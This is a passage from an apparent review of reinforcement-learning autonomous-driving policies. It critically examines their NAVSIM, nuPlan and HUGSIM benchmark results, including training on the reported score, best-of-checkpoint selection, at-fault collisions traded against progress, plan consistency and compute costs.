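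A policy can also be trained and tested in the same simplified traffic. In half of DriveRL's training scenes, the other vehicles follow an approximation of the Intelligent Driver Model, which also controls traffic in nuPlan's reactive test. The researchers tried self-play with up to ten other cars and found little benefit on nuPlan, which they attribute to the benchmark's use of this model. They still chose self-play for their real cars because they expect it to prepare the policy better for human drivers. They report a demonstration in dense city traffic but no measurements from it.

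The full-size DriveZero matches the human drivers' total score of 94.8 on NAVSIM, but this is less impressive than it looks. It scores 93.1 for progress, 2.3 points more than the humans, but only 99.0 for avoiding at-fault collisions. Losing one point over 12,146 test scenes means at least 120 scenes with an at-fault collision, while the humans had none. Some of these collisions may be counted unfairly, because the recorded traffic reacted to the human driver and can't react to the policy. Even so, few passengers would accept a collision in one scene out of 100 in return for 2.3 points of extra progress, yet the two offset each other in the total score.

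DriveZero and the planner from Rao and colleagues both learn to select paths using the same NAVSIM score that their papers report. Rao and colleagues also use the score to choose their training paths. They tested up to 40 saved versions of some networks on the benchmark and reported the best. If 40 such scores were independent, the best would on average be about two standard deviations too high. Saved versions of one network resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but many of the differences being compared are below one point. The HUGSIM results are better evidence because neither team trained on that simulator. Rao and colleagues' refinement stage raised the main HUGSIM score from 36.9 to 44.0. However, HUGSIM reuses several of NAVSIM's components, so it is not a wholly independent measure of good driving.

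None of these scores directly measures whether a policy drives as other road users expect. The closest is the comparison of successive plans in NAVSIM's second version, where a low score means that the car's plan changes a lot from one step to the next. DriveRL scores 18.2 on it in the original scenes and 10.9 in the follow-up scenes, compared with 79.1 and 76.0 for LTF, which clones human driving. When Rao and colleagues added simulated training scenes, their policy's score on this measure in the follow-up scenes fell from 70.6 to 32.3, even though its total score rose. Human recordings contain driving habits that these scores don't measure. The *DriveZero* paper cites a 2026 method called SPICED that adds a small amount of human driving to self-play for this reason.

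Learning by interaction also takes more computation. DriveMLP trained for about 30 hours on four graphics processors, or roughly 112 processor-hours, which is 4.7 times what cloning needed. DriveRL trained for 21 hours on 96 processors, or about 2,000 processor-hours, and went through as much as 330 years of simulated driving. This much driving is feasible because both simulators leave out camera images. The computation needed for rendering is the main reason that DriveZero's camera policy learns from recorded images instead of by driving.
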